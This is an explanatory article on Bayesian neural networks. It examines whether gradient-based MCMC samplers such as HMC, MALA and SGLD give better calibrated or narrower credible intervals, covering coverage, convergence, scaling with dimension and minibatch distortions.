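# Gradient-based posterior sampling in neural networks: whether it gives better calibrated and narrower credible intervals, and how to check

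## What a credible interval from a neural network says

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training finds one good setting of the weights, so the network gives a single answer with no indication of how firmly the data support it. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over weight settings. Settings that fit the data and were plausible beforehand get high probability, and the spread of their outputs for a given input measures the uncertainty of the prediction.

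Computing with such a distribution is hard. The most exact practical method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples by stepping randomly from one weight setting to the next and, if it runs long enough, visits each region in proportion to its probability. Gradient-based samplers choose their steps using the gradient of the log probability, which backpropagation already computes in ordinary training. Radford Neal brought the best known of these samplers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), to neural networks in the 1990s. He argued in *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* that HMC can approximate the true predictive distribution arbitrarily closely, whereas earlier methods replaced the distribution over weights with a Gaussian.

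Advocates of gradient-based samplers often also argue that the gradient concentrates samples where probability is high, which gives better calibrated uncertainty and narrower credible intervals. Testing this claim requires a precise definition of a credible interval and of what makes one good.

### From data to a posterior

Take a regression problem with one numerical input $x$ and one numerical label $y$, and a network with ten hidden units:

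$$f(x,\theta) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j \tanh(a_j + u_j x)$$

The $u_j$, $a_j$ and $w_j$ together with $c$ make 31 weights, which $\theta$ collects. To turn the network into a statistical model one must add a distribution for the label. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, takes the usual one, in which the label is the network's output plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a data set $\mathcal{D}$ of $n$ independent pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, the likelihood, meaning the probability density of the observed labels under a given weight setting, is then

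$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}\big(y_i \mid f(x_i,\theta),\, \sigma^2\big)$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ expresses what the analyst believes about the weights before seeing any data. A common choice is an independent Gaussian for every weight, with mean zero and standard deviation $\alpha$. A prior on the weights is also a prior on the functions the network computes. The random functions Neal draws from a prior whose input weights have standard deviation 5 are much wigglier than those drawn with standard deviation 1. The prior affects how wide an interval is between data points because wigglier functions can stray further there.

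Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

Taking logarithms shows how close this is to ordinary training:

$$\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i,\theta)\big)^2 - \frac{1}{2\alpha^2}\sum_{k=1}^{31}\theta_k^2 + \text{constant}$$

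The first term is the squared error and the second is the penalty on large weights (weight decay). An optimizer climbs towards a peak of this function and stops, whereas a sampler has to represent the whole distribution.

The constant comes from the denominator $p(\mathcal{D})$, an integral over every possible weight setting. Computing it on a grid with ten values per weight would take $10^{31}$ evaluations even for this toy network. MCMC needs only ratios of posterior densities, in which $p(\mathcal{D})$ cancels.

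To predict the label $y_*$ at a new input $x_*$, one averages the network's output distribution over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive distribution, and with $S$ sampled weight settings the integral becomes a plain average:

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta_s)$$

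### Reading an interval off the samples

If a sampler has produced $S = 1000$ weight settings, we can run all 1,000 networks on the same input and sort their outputs. The 50th and 950th outputs are the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the range between them is a 90% credible interval for the network's mean output at that input. A shaded band on a plot consists of many such intervals, each for a single input, so the true curve may well leave a 90% band somewhere.

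This recipe gives an equal-tailed interval, with 5% of the samples beyond each end. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, also describe the highest-density interval, the smallest one that holds the stated share of the probability. On a skewed posterior it is narrower than the equal-tailed interval, so two analysts can report different widths from the same samples.

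A credible interval for the mean output leaves out the noise in a new label. A prediction interval includes it, and is computed by adding a fresh random draw of the noise to each of the 1,000 outputs before sorting. If the noise standard deviation $\sigma$ is unknown, it gets its own prior, the sampler draws it along with the weights, and each network uses its own value. In an invented example, the 1,000 outputs are roughly Gaussian around 2.0 with standard deviation 0.24, and the noise has standard deviation 0.5. The 90% credible interval runs from 1.61 to 2.39, a width of 0.79, and the 90% prediction interval runs from 1.09 to 2.91, a width of 1.82. If another method halved the spread of the outputs to 0.12, the credible interval would shrink by half but the prediction interval by only about 7%, because most of its width comes from the noise.

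Confusing the two can also make a calibration test misleading. In the same example, a well-calibrated 90% credible interval would contain only about 52% of new labels, so a tester who scored it against labels would wrongly call it overconfident.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The two intervals correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right function, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same sort leaves it where it was. The variance of a prediction splits exactly into the two:

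$$\operatorname{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\mathcal{D}}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta\mid\mathcal{D}}\big(\mathbb{E}[y_*\mid x_*,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Given posterior samples, the aleatoric part of the predictive variance is the average of the networks' noise variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of the outputs across networks. A credible interval for the mean output reflects only the epistemic part.

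The split between noise and ignorance is less clear-cut than the formula suggests. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, because the same variation may count as noise under one model and as ignorance under a richer one. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random for a model that ignores the die's motion but predictable, in principle, for one that tracks it.

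In classification the labels are categories, so a credible interval is usually for a class probability, such as the probability that a pixel shows a target. Each sampled network gives its own value for that probability, and two percentiles of these values are the ends of the interval.

### Alternatives to sampling

Most practitioners avoid MCMC because it takes so much computation, and any claim that its intervals are narrower is implicitly a comparison with one of the methods they use instead. Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own independent distribution, usually a Gaussian, and optimizes these distributions to be as close to the posterior as that restriction allows. The Laplace approximation places one Gaussian at a peak of the posterior and sets its spread from the curvature there. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained in the ordinary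 way from different random starts. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at every prediction and treats the scatter over repeated runs as uncertainty. The bootstrap trains each of many networks on a new data set drawn with replacement from the original.

Only some of these methods aim to approximate the posterior. The bootstrap imitates the effect of collecting different data. A deep ensemble captures the effect of different starting points, and Sommer and Rügamer (2026) note in *Position* that it validly approximates the posterior only in special cases. Intervals from these methods can therefore differ in width because the methods measure different things.

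### Coverage and calibration

A 90% credible interval contains 90% of the posterior probability, given the data set, the network and the prior. Because that probability depends on the analyst's model, such intervals may not contain the truth 90% of the time. The frequency with which they do is called coverage, and it has to be checked empirically. *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems* (Ries, Baiyasi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 90% interval with 70% coverage as too optimistic and one with 99% coverage as too conservative.

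Credible intervals from an exact posterior are guaranteed to have the right coverage on average when the true weights are drawn from the prior and the data are simulated from the model with those weights. Given the data, those weights are distributed according to the posterior, so a 90% interval contains the output they produce with probability 90%. The guarantee does not extend to one fixed true function, especially one that the prior would hardly ever produce. Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, credible intervals come to agree with frequentist ones as data accumulate, but the theorem requires a correct model and regularity conditions. Neural networks violate those conditions, for example because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, so no single weight setting is the true one.

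Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated classifier gives a probability of 70% to each of many events, about 70% of them happen. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting predictions into bins by confidence. A method that produces intervals is calibrated if they have correct coverage at every level, including 50%, 90% and 99%.

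A model can have well calibrated class probabilities and still have bad credible intervals around them. Ries and colleagues showed this on 100 simulated two-class data sets, where they knew the true class probability at every point. They fitted small networks, with two layers of ten units, by several methods. MCMC and a deep ensemble had the same expected calibration error (ECE), 0.04, but their 90% credible intervals covered the true probability 91% of the time with MCMC and only 48% of the time with the ensemble.

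### Three claims in one

The argument for gradient-based samplers combines three claims, each of which can hold or fail without the others:

1. The gradient brings the samples into the region that holds most of the posterior probability, and moves them around in it, at a cost that one can afford.
2. The credible intervals that result are calibrated.
3. Those intervals are narrower than the ones another method gives.

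Using the gradient makes posterior samples usable sooner, but it does not change the width of the posterior. HMC, which uses the gradient, has the same target posterior as a random-walk sampler, which proposes small steps in arbitrary directions. Both would therefore return the same interval if they ran for long enough. Neal calls the random walk "hopelessly slow" for anything beyond toy networks, which is a strong reason to use the gradient.

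Calibration depends on the model as well as on the sampler. Suppose the analyst fixes the noise standard deviation at $\sigma = 0.25$ when it is really 0.5. The likelihood then weights every squared error four times too heavily, so the posterior concentrates around functions that fit the noise, and the intervals are too narrow even if the sampler is exact.

Good calibration also doesn't show that the sampling worked. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, warn that strong benchmark results do not imply an accurate approximation to the posterior average. In a small example, Haußmann and colleagues trained classifiers on two interleaved crescents of points, with a square in the middle containing no data. HMC and mean-field variational inference both reached a calibration error of 0.032. But the variational network treated its uncertainty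 inside the empty square as aleatoric, as if it came from noisy data rather than missing data, while HMC cleanly separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

A claim that credible intervals are narrower is meaningful only if it names the method they are compared with. In the Sandia simulation, the average width of the 90% intervals was 0.22 for MCMC, 0.38 for variational inference and 0.09 for the deep ensemble, so the MCMC intervals were narrower than those from variational inference but more than twice as wide as those from the deep ensemble. The claim also needs to specify the inputs. In a one-dimensional regression by Haußmann and colleagues, four methods gave similar bands where there was training data and visibly different ones beyond it.

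A narrow interval sometimes comes from a sampler that has failed. In a one-dimensional regression in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), HMC understated the uncertainty much more than variational inference did. A likely reason is that the chain mixed poorly, staying in one part of the posterior and missing the rest. Better mixing would then make the intervals wider.

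Narrower intervals are useful because they leave fewer cases undecided. Ries and colleagues also trained their networks to find green discs hidden in a simulated aerial image of a suburb, and counted a pixel as settled when its whole 80% interval lay above 0.8 or below 0.2. The MCMC networks settled 81% of the test pixels, the deep ensemble 71% and variational inference 27%. An analyst with 1.5 million pixels to check would want as many settled as possible, but an overconfident method also settles many pixels, and the image alone could not show which method's narrow intervals were justified. Ries and colleagues therefore turned to simulated data and looked for the method with the narrowest intervals among those whose coverage matched the stated level. This rule picks MCMC, with a width of 0.22, over the ensemble, which had a width of 0.09 but did not match the stated coverage.

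## What the gradient changes in a sampler

Random-walk Metropolis, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) and HMC all repeatedly propose new weights from the current ones, then accept or reject the proposal by a rule that leaves the posterior unchanged. MALA and HMC use the gradient to make better proposals. Whether this also makes credible intervals narrower depends on how long the sampler runs and on what the alternative sampler would have done in the same time.

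### Proposals and the acceptance rule

Let $\pi(\theta)$ be the posterior density of the weights, and $q(\theta'\mid\theta)$ the density with which a sampler at $\theta$ proposes $\theta'$. The Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts the proposal with probability

$$a(\theta'\mid\theta) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(\theta')\,q(\theta\mid\theta')}{\pi(\theta)\,q(\theta'\mid\theta)}\right)$$

After a rejection the chain stays where it is, and the current weights count once more as a sample. To see why the rule works, suppose the chain has already reached the posterior. Moves from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ then occur at the rate

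$$\pi(\theta)\,q(\theta'\mid\theta)\,a(\theta'\mid\theta) = \min\big(\pi(\theta)\,q(\theta'\mid\theta),\ \pi(\theta')\,q(\theta\mid\theta')\big)$$

Swapping $\theta$ and $\theta'$ does not change the right-hand side, so moves in the two directions balance. The posterior therefore remains the chain's stationary distribution whatever the proposal, and a bad proposal only makes sampling slower.

Random-walk Metropolis adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every weight:

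$$\theta' = \theta + s\,z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The noise is symmetric, so $q$ cancels from the acceptance rule. The sampler always accepts a move to higher posterior density, and it accepts a move that lowers the log density by 2 with probability $e^{-2}$, about 14%.

MALA adds a push uphill. Beskos, Pillai and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm*, write its proposal as

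$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{h}{2}\,\nabla\log\pi(\theta) + \sqrt{h}\,z$$

This update is gradient ascent plus noise, and removing the gradient leaves a random walk. The gradient differs between $\theta$ and $\theta'$, so the proposal density $q$ no longer cancels and the acceptance rule has to include it. Mini-batch samplers usually skip this rule, which changes the distribution being sampled. On a standard Gaussian with step size $h = 0.5$, the uncorrected sampler settles at a variance of 1.14 instead of 1, which makes its intervals about 7% too wide.

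HMC makes much longer moves. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares the sampler to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface whose height is $U(\theta) = -\log\pi(\theta)$. The puck has a momentum $p$, with one component per weight, and a total energy $H(\theta,p) = U(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}|p|^2$. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw a fresh momentum $p$ from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$.
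2. Simulate the motion for $L$ "leapfrog" steps of size $\varepsilon$, each consisting of three updates:

$$p \leftarrow p + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla\log\pi(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \varepsilon\,p, \qquad p \leftarrow p + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla\log\pi(\theta)$$

3. Accept the end point $(\theta', p')$ with probability $\min\big(1, \exp(H(\theta,p) - H(\theta',p'))\big)$, and otherwise keep $\theta$.

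An exact simulation would conserve the energy, so the sampler would accept every end point. Leapfrog steps conserve it only approximately. In one of Neal's examples, the energy rises by 0.41 along the trajectory, which gives an acceptance probability of 0.66. The acceptance rule needs no correction for $q$ because leapfrog motion is reversible and preserves volume. With $L = 1$, HMC reduces to MALA with $h = \varepsilon^2$.

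Fresh momentum matters as much as the gradient. Energy stays nearly constant along a trajectory, so without new momentum the sampler could not rise above its starting energy and would miss the lower-density parts of the posterior.

### Why long moves help

Momentum keeps HMC moving in one direction for many steps. Neal illustrates the benefit with a two-dimensional Gaussian whose variables have standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.98. The distribution is a narrow ridge, with a standard deviation of 1.41 along it and 0.14 across it. If steps are much larger than the ridge's width, the sampler rejects most of them. A random walk's distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it needs about 100 accepted steps to travel ten ridge-widths, while HMC needs about ten.

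In this example, a random walk with a proposal standard deviation of 2.0 does about as well as HMC. Only 6% of its moves are accepted, but those moves are long enough to make up for the rejections. Such long jumps work only when the distribution is tight in a single direction. Neal's more typical case has 100 independent variables with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. To equalize computing time, he gave random-walk Metropolis 150 updates for every HMC trajectory of 150 leapfrog steps. After 1,000 iterations, HMC's errors in the estimated means were roughly a tenth as large as random-walk Metropolis's for nearly all the variables.

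### One posterior, one set of intervals

The acceptance rule preserves the same posterior in all three algorithms, so fully converged runs give the same credible intervals with or without the gradient, apart from sampling noise.

If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the width of a 90% interval estimated from 1,000 independent draws has a standard error of about 3%, or about 12% with 50 draws. A gradient-based sampler usually yields more independent draws per hour, so its interval widths vary less between runs, but they don't tend to be smaller.

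If two samplers give credible intervals whose widths differ by more than Monte Carlo error, at least one sampler has not converged, or they are sampling different posteriors. For example, if HMC intervals are half as wide as random-walk intervals on the same network, prior and data, something is wrong with at least one of the runs.

### Samples avoid the peak

The gradient guides a sampler toward the region that holds most of the posterior probability, which in high dimensions is far from the peak of the density. Descriptions of gradient-based samplers often suggest instead that they seek out the best-fitting weights. Beskos and colleagues write that HMC uses the derivative to guide the trajectory "towards areas of high probability". *Choosing the right MCMC sampler* (2026), a benchmark of gradient-free methods, says the gradient lets a sampler follow the contours of regions of high posterior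 density. Both descriptions are fair if they refer to the region that holds most of the probability.

A standard Gaussian over $d = 10{,}000$ independent weights has its highest density at the origin. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is a sum of 10,000 squared standard normal variables, with mean 10,000 and standard deviation 141, so the distance is about 100, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The log density is a constant minus half the squared distance, so it is about 5,000 lower at a typical sample than at the origin. The chance that a sample lies within 90 of the origin is below $10^{-44}$.

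Samples lie far from the peak because there is much more volume there. At distance $r$ the density is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, while the surface of the sphere of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^{d-1}$. With $d = 10{,}000$, moving inwards from 100 to 99 multiplies the density by $e^{99.5}$ but divides the surface by $e^{100.5}$, so the inner shell holds less probability. Betancourt (2017), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, calls the region where density and volume balance the typical set, and argues that only this region contributes appreciably to posterior averages. Even with only 31 standard Gaussian weights, samples lie about 5.5 from the peak, again give or take 0.7.

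A network's posterior shares much of the geometry of a standard Gaussian, though it isn't one. Izmailov and colleagues estimated the posterior standard deviation of every weight in an image classifier and a text classifier, and for most weights it was close to the prior's. The data barely constrain those weights individually, so each adds to the distance from the peak much as a coordinate of the Gaussian does.

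Following the gradient alone leads a sampler out of the typical set and toward the posterior's peak. Betancourt compares the peak to a planet and the gradient to its gravity. A satellite at rest crashes, but one with enough sideways momentum stays in orbit. HMC's random momentum similarly keeps the sampler from falling into the peak, as does the noise in MALA.

A method that gathers its samples at the peak is an optimizer, and its intervals are too narrow. Suppose a faulty sampler drew from the 10,000-dimensional Gaussian at around 50 from the peak, half the proper distance. Each weight's 90% interval would run from −0.82 to 0.82 instead of from −1.64 to 1.64, and it would contain only 59% of the posterior probability. The samples would all have high posterior density, which a tester could easily mistake for evidence of good sampling.

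### How the cost grows with dimension

The gradient is useful because it speeds up sampling. A well-developed theory quantifies the speedup for an idealized target made of $d$ independent components with the same distribution, once the chain has reached the typical set.

Neal derives the scaling from the energy error, which is the drop in log density for the random walk and the rise in $H$ for HMC. When a random walk changes each component by an amount of order $s$, the average error is of order $s^2$ per component and $d s^2$ in total. The total must stay near 1 to keep the acceptance rate reasonable, so $s$ must shrink as $d^{-1/2}$. The random walk takes about $s^{-2}$ steps to cross the distribution, so the number of steps grows as $d$. In HMC the leapfrog error for one component is of order $\varepsilon^2$, but positive and negative errors largely cancel and leave an average of order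 $\varepsilon^4$. The total is of order $d\varepsilon^4$, so $\varepsilon$ shrinks only as $d^{-1/4}$. HMC crosses the distribution in a straight run of about $1/\varepsilon$ steps, which grows as $d^{1/4}$. MALA has a small one-step error but still moves as a random walk, and its number of steps grows as $d^{1/3}$.

Beskos and colleagues prove the $d^{1/4}$ result for HMC and take the other two rates from earlier work by Gareth Roberts and co-authors. They also give the acceptance rate at which each method is most efficient. The last column of the table applies the theory to the standard Gaussian with 10,000 weights and shows how many steps a well-tuned sampler needs to give as much information about one weight as a single independent draw.

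| Sampler | Steps per independent draw grow as | Most efficient acceptance rate | Steps per independent draw, $d = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk Metropolis | $d$ | 23% | about 30,000 |
| MALA | $d^{1/3}$ | 57% | about 55 |
| HMC | $d^{1/4}$ | 65% | about 17 leapfrog steps |

Evaluating a gradient takes a few times as much computation as evaluating the density alone, but this overhead is small compared with a ratio of this size. Scaling better than $d^{1/4}$ is also possible. Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis (2026), in *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms*, construct samplers related to MALA whose proposal variance shrinks as $1/d^{\mu}$, where $\mu$ can be arbitrarily small.

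This depends heavily on the assumption that the chain has already reached the target distribution. A sampler can cross the space without having converged. According to *Algorithmic warm starts for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2026), a recent proof shows that the $d^{1/4}$ rate is also a convergence time if the starting distribution is already close to the target. From a poor start, HMC with a fixed trajectory length needs at least order $d^{1/2}$ steps even on Gaussian targets, according to earlier results reviewed in *A Theoretical Comparison of No-U-Turn Sampler Variants* (2026). Randomizing the number of leapfrog steps restores $d^{1/4}$. For MALA, the best general bounds grow as $d^{1/2}$ even from a good start, as *A spectral gap for Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* (2026) reports, and matching lower bounds rule out much improvement.

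Real posteriors are also much less regular than a standard Gaussian. Izmailov and colleagues needed about 70,000 leapfrog steps for a single HMC proposal on their image classifier. They based the trajectory length of 0.70 on the prior's standard deviation of 0.45, because most weights can vary that much. But they needed a step size of 0.00001 to keep the acceptance rate up. As with Neal's narrow ridge, but on a much larger scale, the most constrained directions limit the step size while the least constrained ones determine how far the trajectory must go.

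### Intervals from an unfinished run

An unconverged random walk can err in either direction, depending on where it started and how the analyst pools the samples.

A single chain that has barely moved gives intervals that are too narrow. Suppose a well-tuned random walk starts at a typical point of the 10,000-dimensional Gaussian, where each weight has a true standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of any one weight along the chain is about 0.15 after 1,000 steps, 0.43 after 10,000, 0.86 after 100,000 and 0.99 after a million. Better sampling gives wider intervals here, so an analyst who chose the sampler with the narrowest intervals would choose the one that had stayed near its starting point.

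Pooling several chains can give intervals that are too wide, because the chains may still be spread out from their starting points. If the starting values of one weight have a standard deviation of 3 across chains, the standard deviation is still about 1.8 after 10,000 steps. In a neural network, the chains usually start from random weights that fit the data badly, so at first their outputs differ much more than outputs sampled from the posterior would. When the model also estimates the label noise, a poor fit raises that estimate, which widens the prediction intervals as well.

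Using the gradient shortens these phases but does not eliminate them. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested gradient-based sampling on Bayesian neural networks and found that intervals from few samples and few chains contained the observed labels too rarely. Coverage came close to the stated levels on all the data sets as the number of samples and chains increased. Neal warns that in HMC, a step size suited to one region of the posterior can make trajectories unstable in another, so a run may never visit a region that holds substantial probability. He also notes that isolated peaks trap HMC as easily as they trap any other sampler that makes local moves.

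Accurate predictions do not show that a sampler has converged. In *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019) found that chains that had not converged in the weights of small classifiers could still yield highly accurate predictions. Such chains may be enough for someone who wants only predictions, but they give no assurance about the width of an interval, which depends on the spread of the samples and not just on their average.

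### Experiments with and without the gradient

The cleanest way to isolate the gradient's effect is to run samplers with and without it on the same network, prior and data. *Langevin-gradient parallel tempering for Bayesian neural learning* (Chandra, Jain and colleagues, 2018) came close to this. It modelled six time series with a network of four inputs, five hidden units and 31 weights. Ten chains ran in parallel, some of them on flattened versions of the posterior, and exchanged positions so that a chain could escape from a poor region. One version of the sampler proposed only random-walk moves. The other used a Langevin proposal, which shifts the random walk along the gradient as in MALA, for half of its moves.

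On the Hénon series, a chaotic sequence, the average test error fell from 0.120 with the random walk to 0.019 with the gradient. On a series of laser measurements, it fell from 0.057 to 0.035. On the Mackey–Glass and Rössler series, the two versions had practically equal errors. The gradient runs took about two and a half times as long, and Chandra and colleagues did not give the random walk the extra time, so part of its higher error may come from shorter runs.

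Two converged samplers with the same target cannot differ sixfold in error, so the random walk on the Hénon series had evidently not reached the bulk of the posterior. The gradient run may not have converged either. Its training error averaged 0.020 but fell as low as 0.0025, a wider range than one would expect from a converged chain with several hundred training points.

Chandra and colleagues report no interval widths, coverage or calibration, but their model estimates the noise variance together with the weights. With a training error about six times as large, the random walk would therefore infer noise about six times as large, and its prediction intervals on the Hénon series would be wider in roughly the same proportion. This is probably what people have in mind when they say that gradients narrow the intervals. Gradients do narrow them in a run of fixed length, because they help the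 sampler escape a bad fit.

Their classification results support the same conclusion. On the Iris flower data, the random walk accepted 95% of its proposals, far above the efficient rate of 23%, which suggests its steps were too small to move far. Its average test accuracy was 50%, compared with 97% for the Langevin version with the smaller of two gradient step sizes.

The gradient's advantage does not hold over every gradient-free method. *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks* (2024) tests a proposal called pCN, which shrinks the current parameters slightly and adds a draw from the prior. In networks with one hidden layer of 512 to 8,192 units, its acceptance rate rose steadily with width, while that of a standard Langevin sampler generally fell. Adding the gradient to pCN helped less as the networks grew, and in some settings the version without it had the higher acceptance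 rate. A high acceptance rate does not mean that a chain travels far, so the result shows only that a random proposal matched to the prior can maintain its acceptance rate as the number of weights grows.

None of these experiments measures interval width or coverage with and without the gradient on the same network. A direct test would compare the two samplers after equal computing time and again after both have converged. The theory predicts that any difference in width at the first comparison will be gone by the second.

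## Choosing a sampler for a deep network

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC with about 70,000 gradients over the whole training set for every proposal, which few analysts have the computing power to do. Samplers that need less computation estimate the gradient from a small batch of data, skip the accept-or-reject step or start from trained networks, and many do all three. Each shortcut changes the distribution that the samples come from, so it can also change the width of the credible intervals.

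### Three sources of error

Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, divide the error of a sampled prediction into three parts:

- Initialization error arises because the chain has not yet moved from its starting point to the distribution it will eventually settle on.
- Discretization error arises because a computer simulates the sampler's motion in steps of finite size. Without an accept-or-reject step, the chain settles on a distribution that differs from the posterior.
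- Monte Carlo error arises because the analyst has only a finite number of samples, and successive samples resemble each other.

Initialization error can make intervals too wide or too narrow, as in the unfinished runs described earlier. Discretization error usually makes them wider, at least in the simple cases where the exact answer is known. Monte Carlo error mainly makes their widths vary from run to run.

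A longer run reduces initialization and Monte Carlo error but leaves discretization error unchanged, so a sampler can give stable intervals of the wrong width. Estimating the gradient from a small batch also distorts the chain's final distribution. Like discretization error, this distortion shrinks with the step size, but it can be far larger.

### Full-batch HMC and the No-U-Turn Sampler

Full-batch HMC keeps the accept-or-reject step, which removes discretization error. The analyst has to choose the trajectory length, and a poor choice can waste computation. *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (Chok, 2026) illustrates this with a standard Gaussian, where the exact motion is a rotation. A trajectory of length $\pi/2$ ends at a draw independent of the starting point, one of length $\pi$ ends at the starting point's mirror image, and one of length $2\pi$ ends where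 it began. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) avoids the choice by extending each trajectory until it starts to double back.

NUTS needs many gradient evaluations. On small regression networks, Sommer and colleagues found that it nearly always ran close to its default cap of 1,024 per sample, so drawing 1,000 samples after 100 warm-up samples took about 1.1 million gradients, each over the full data set.

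When HMC and NUTS give inaccurate credible intervals for a neural network, the intervals tend to be too narrow, because a single chain often stays in one region of the posterior.

A variant called symmetric split HMC splits the data into batches within each trajectory. This saves memory, but every sample still requires a pass through all the data. Drawing 200 samples for an image classifier with 61,706 weights took 15.5 hours.

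### Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics

Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) in 2011. It replaces the full gradient with an estimate from a random batch $\mathcal{B}$ of $B$ observations out of $n$:

$$\hat g(\theta) = \nabla\log p(\theta) + \frac{n}{B}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)$$

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{h}{2}\,\hat g(\theta) + \sqrt{h}\,z, \qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

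The factor $n/B$ makes the estimate correct on average. The second line is the MALA proposal with the estimated gradient. The sampler accepts every move because an exact accept-or-reject step would need the full data set again.

A posterior with a single weight shows what the batches do. Suppose the posterior is a standard Gaussian, so that the exact gradient is $-\theta$, and the batch adds noise of variance $v$ to it. Once the chain has settled, its variance $V$ is the same before and after each step:

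$$V = \Big(1-\frac{h}{2}\Big)^2 V + \frac{h^2 v}{4} + h \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V = \frac{1 + hv/4}{1 - h/4}$$

The correct variance is 1. The denominator comes from the finite step. With an exact gradient and $h = 0.5$, it gives the variance of 1.14 mentioned earlier. Chok derives the same formula with a differently scaled step. The term $hv/4$ in the numerator comes from the batches.

This second effect can be very large. If the weight is the mean of $n$ noisy observations, and we measure it in units of its posterior standard deviation, then $v$ is about $n/B$, the number of batches in one pass through the data. With 50,000 observations and batches of 500, $v$ is 100, so at $h = 0.5$ the variance is 15.4 and the intervals are almost four times too wide.

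Reducing $h$ to 0.004 lowers the variance to 1.10 and makes the intervals only 5% too wide. But the chain then needs about 1,000 steps, or ten passes through the data, to give as much information about the mean as one independent draw. A full-batch Langevin sampler that accepts every move and has the same excess variance also needs about ten passes. Minibatches save memory and speed up the early phase of a run, but in this example they do not reduce the computation needed for accurate sampling.

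The problem grows with the data set. *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2018) analyses SGLD with a step size proportional to $1/n$, which keeps $h$ fixed relative to the posterior. The posterior variance shrinks as $1/n$, but the variance of the SGLD samples does not shrink. Intervals from SGLD would hardly change with ten times as much data, when they should be about a third as wide. The sample variance does shrink at the correct rate for Langevin sampling with the full gradient and for a version of SGLD with less gradient noise. Such versions typically compute the full gradient once at a fixed point and use each batch only to estimate the difference from it.

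Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) show in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* that SGLD overestimates the posterior covariance whenever the step size does not go to zero. As the step size goes to zero, the error vanishes, but the chain also stops moving. According to *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024), one can expect the mean of the samples to be more accurate than their variance. A network sampled with SGLD could therefore predict well but have credible intervals that are far too wide.

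### Momentum, cycles and corrections

Stochastic-gradient HMC (SGHMC) adds momentum, so that the chain keeps its direction over many batches. In its simplest form each step is

$$p \leftarrow p + \varepsilon\,\hat g(\theta) - \gamma\varepsilon\,p + \sqrt{2\gamma\varepsilon}\,z, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \varepsilon\,p$$

where $\gamma$ is a friction coefficient. Batch noise keeps adding energy, which friction drains. In the Gaussian example the variance is too large by a factor of roughly $1 + \varepsilon v/(2\gamma)$. More friction reduces the excess, but it also brings the sampler closer to a random walk.

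Cyclical SGLD varies the step size instead. Each cycle starts with large steps that move the chain to a new region and ends with tiny ones, when the sampler collects samples. On an image classifier with 11.2 million weights, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, used four cycles in which the step size fell by a factor of 200. The tiny steps nearly eliminate the inflation but barely move the chain, so samples from one cycle tend to be too similar. The width of the final interval then depends mostly on how far apart the regions reached by different cycles are.

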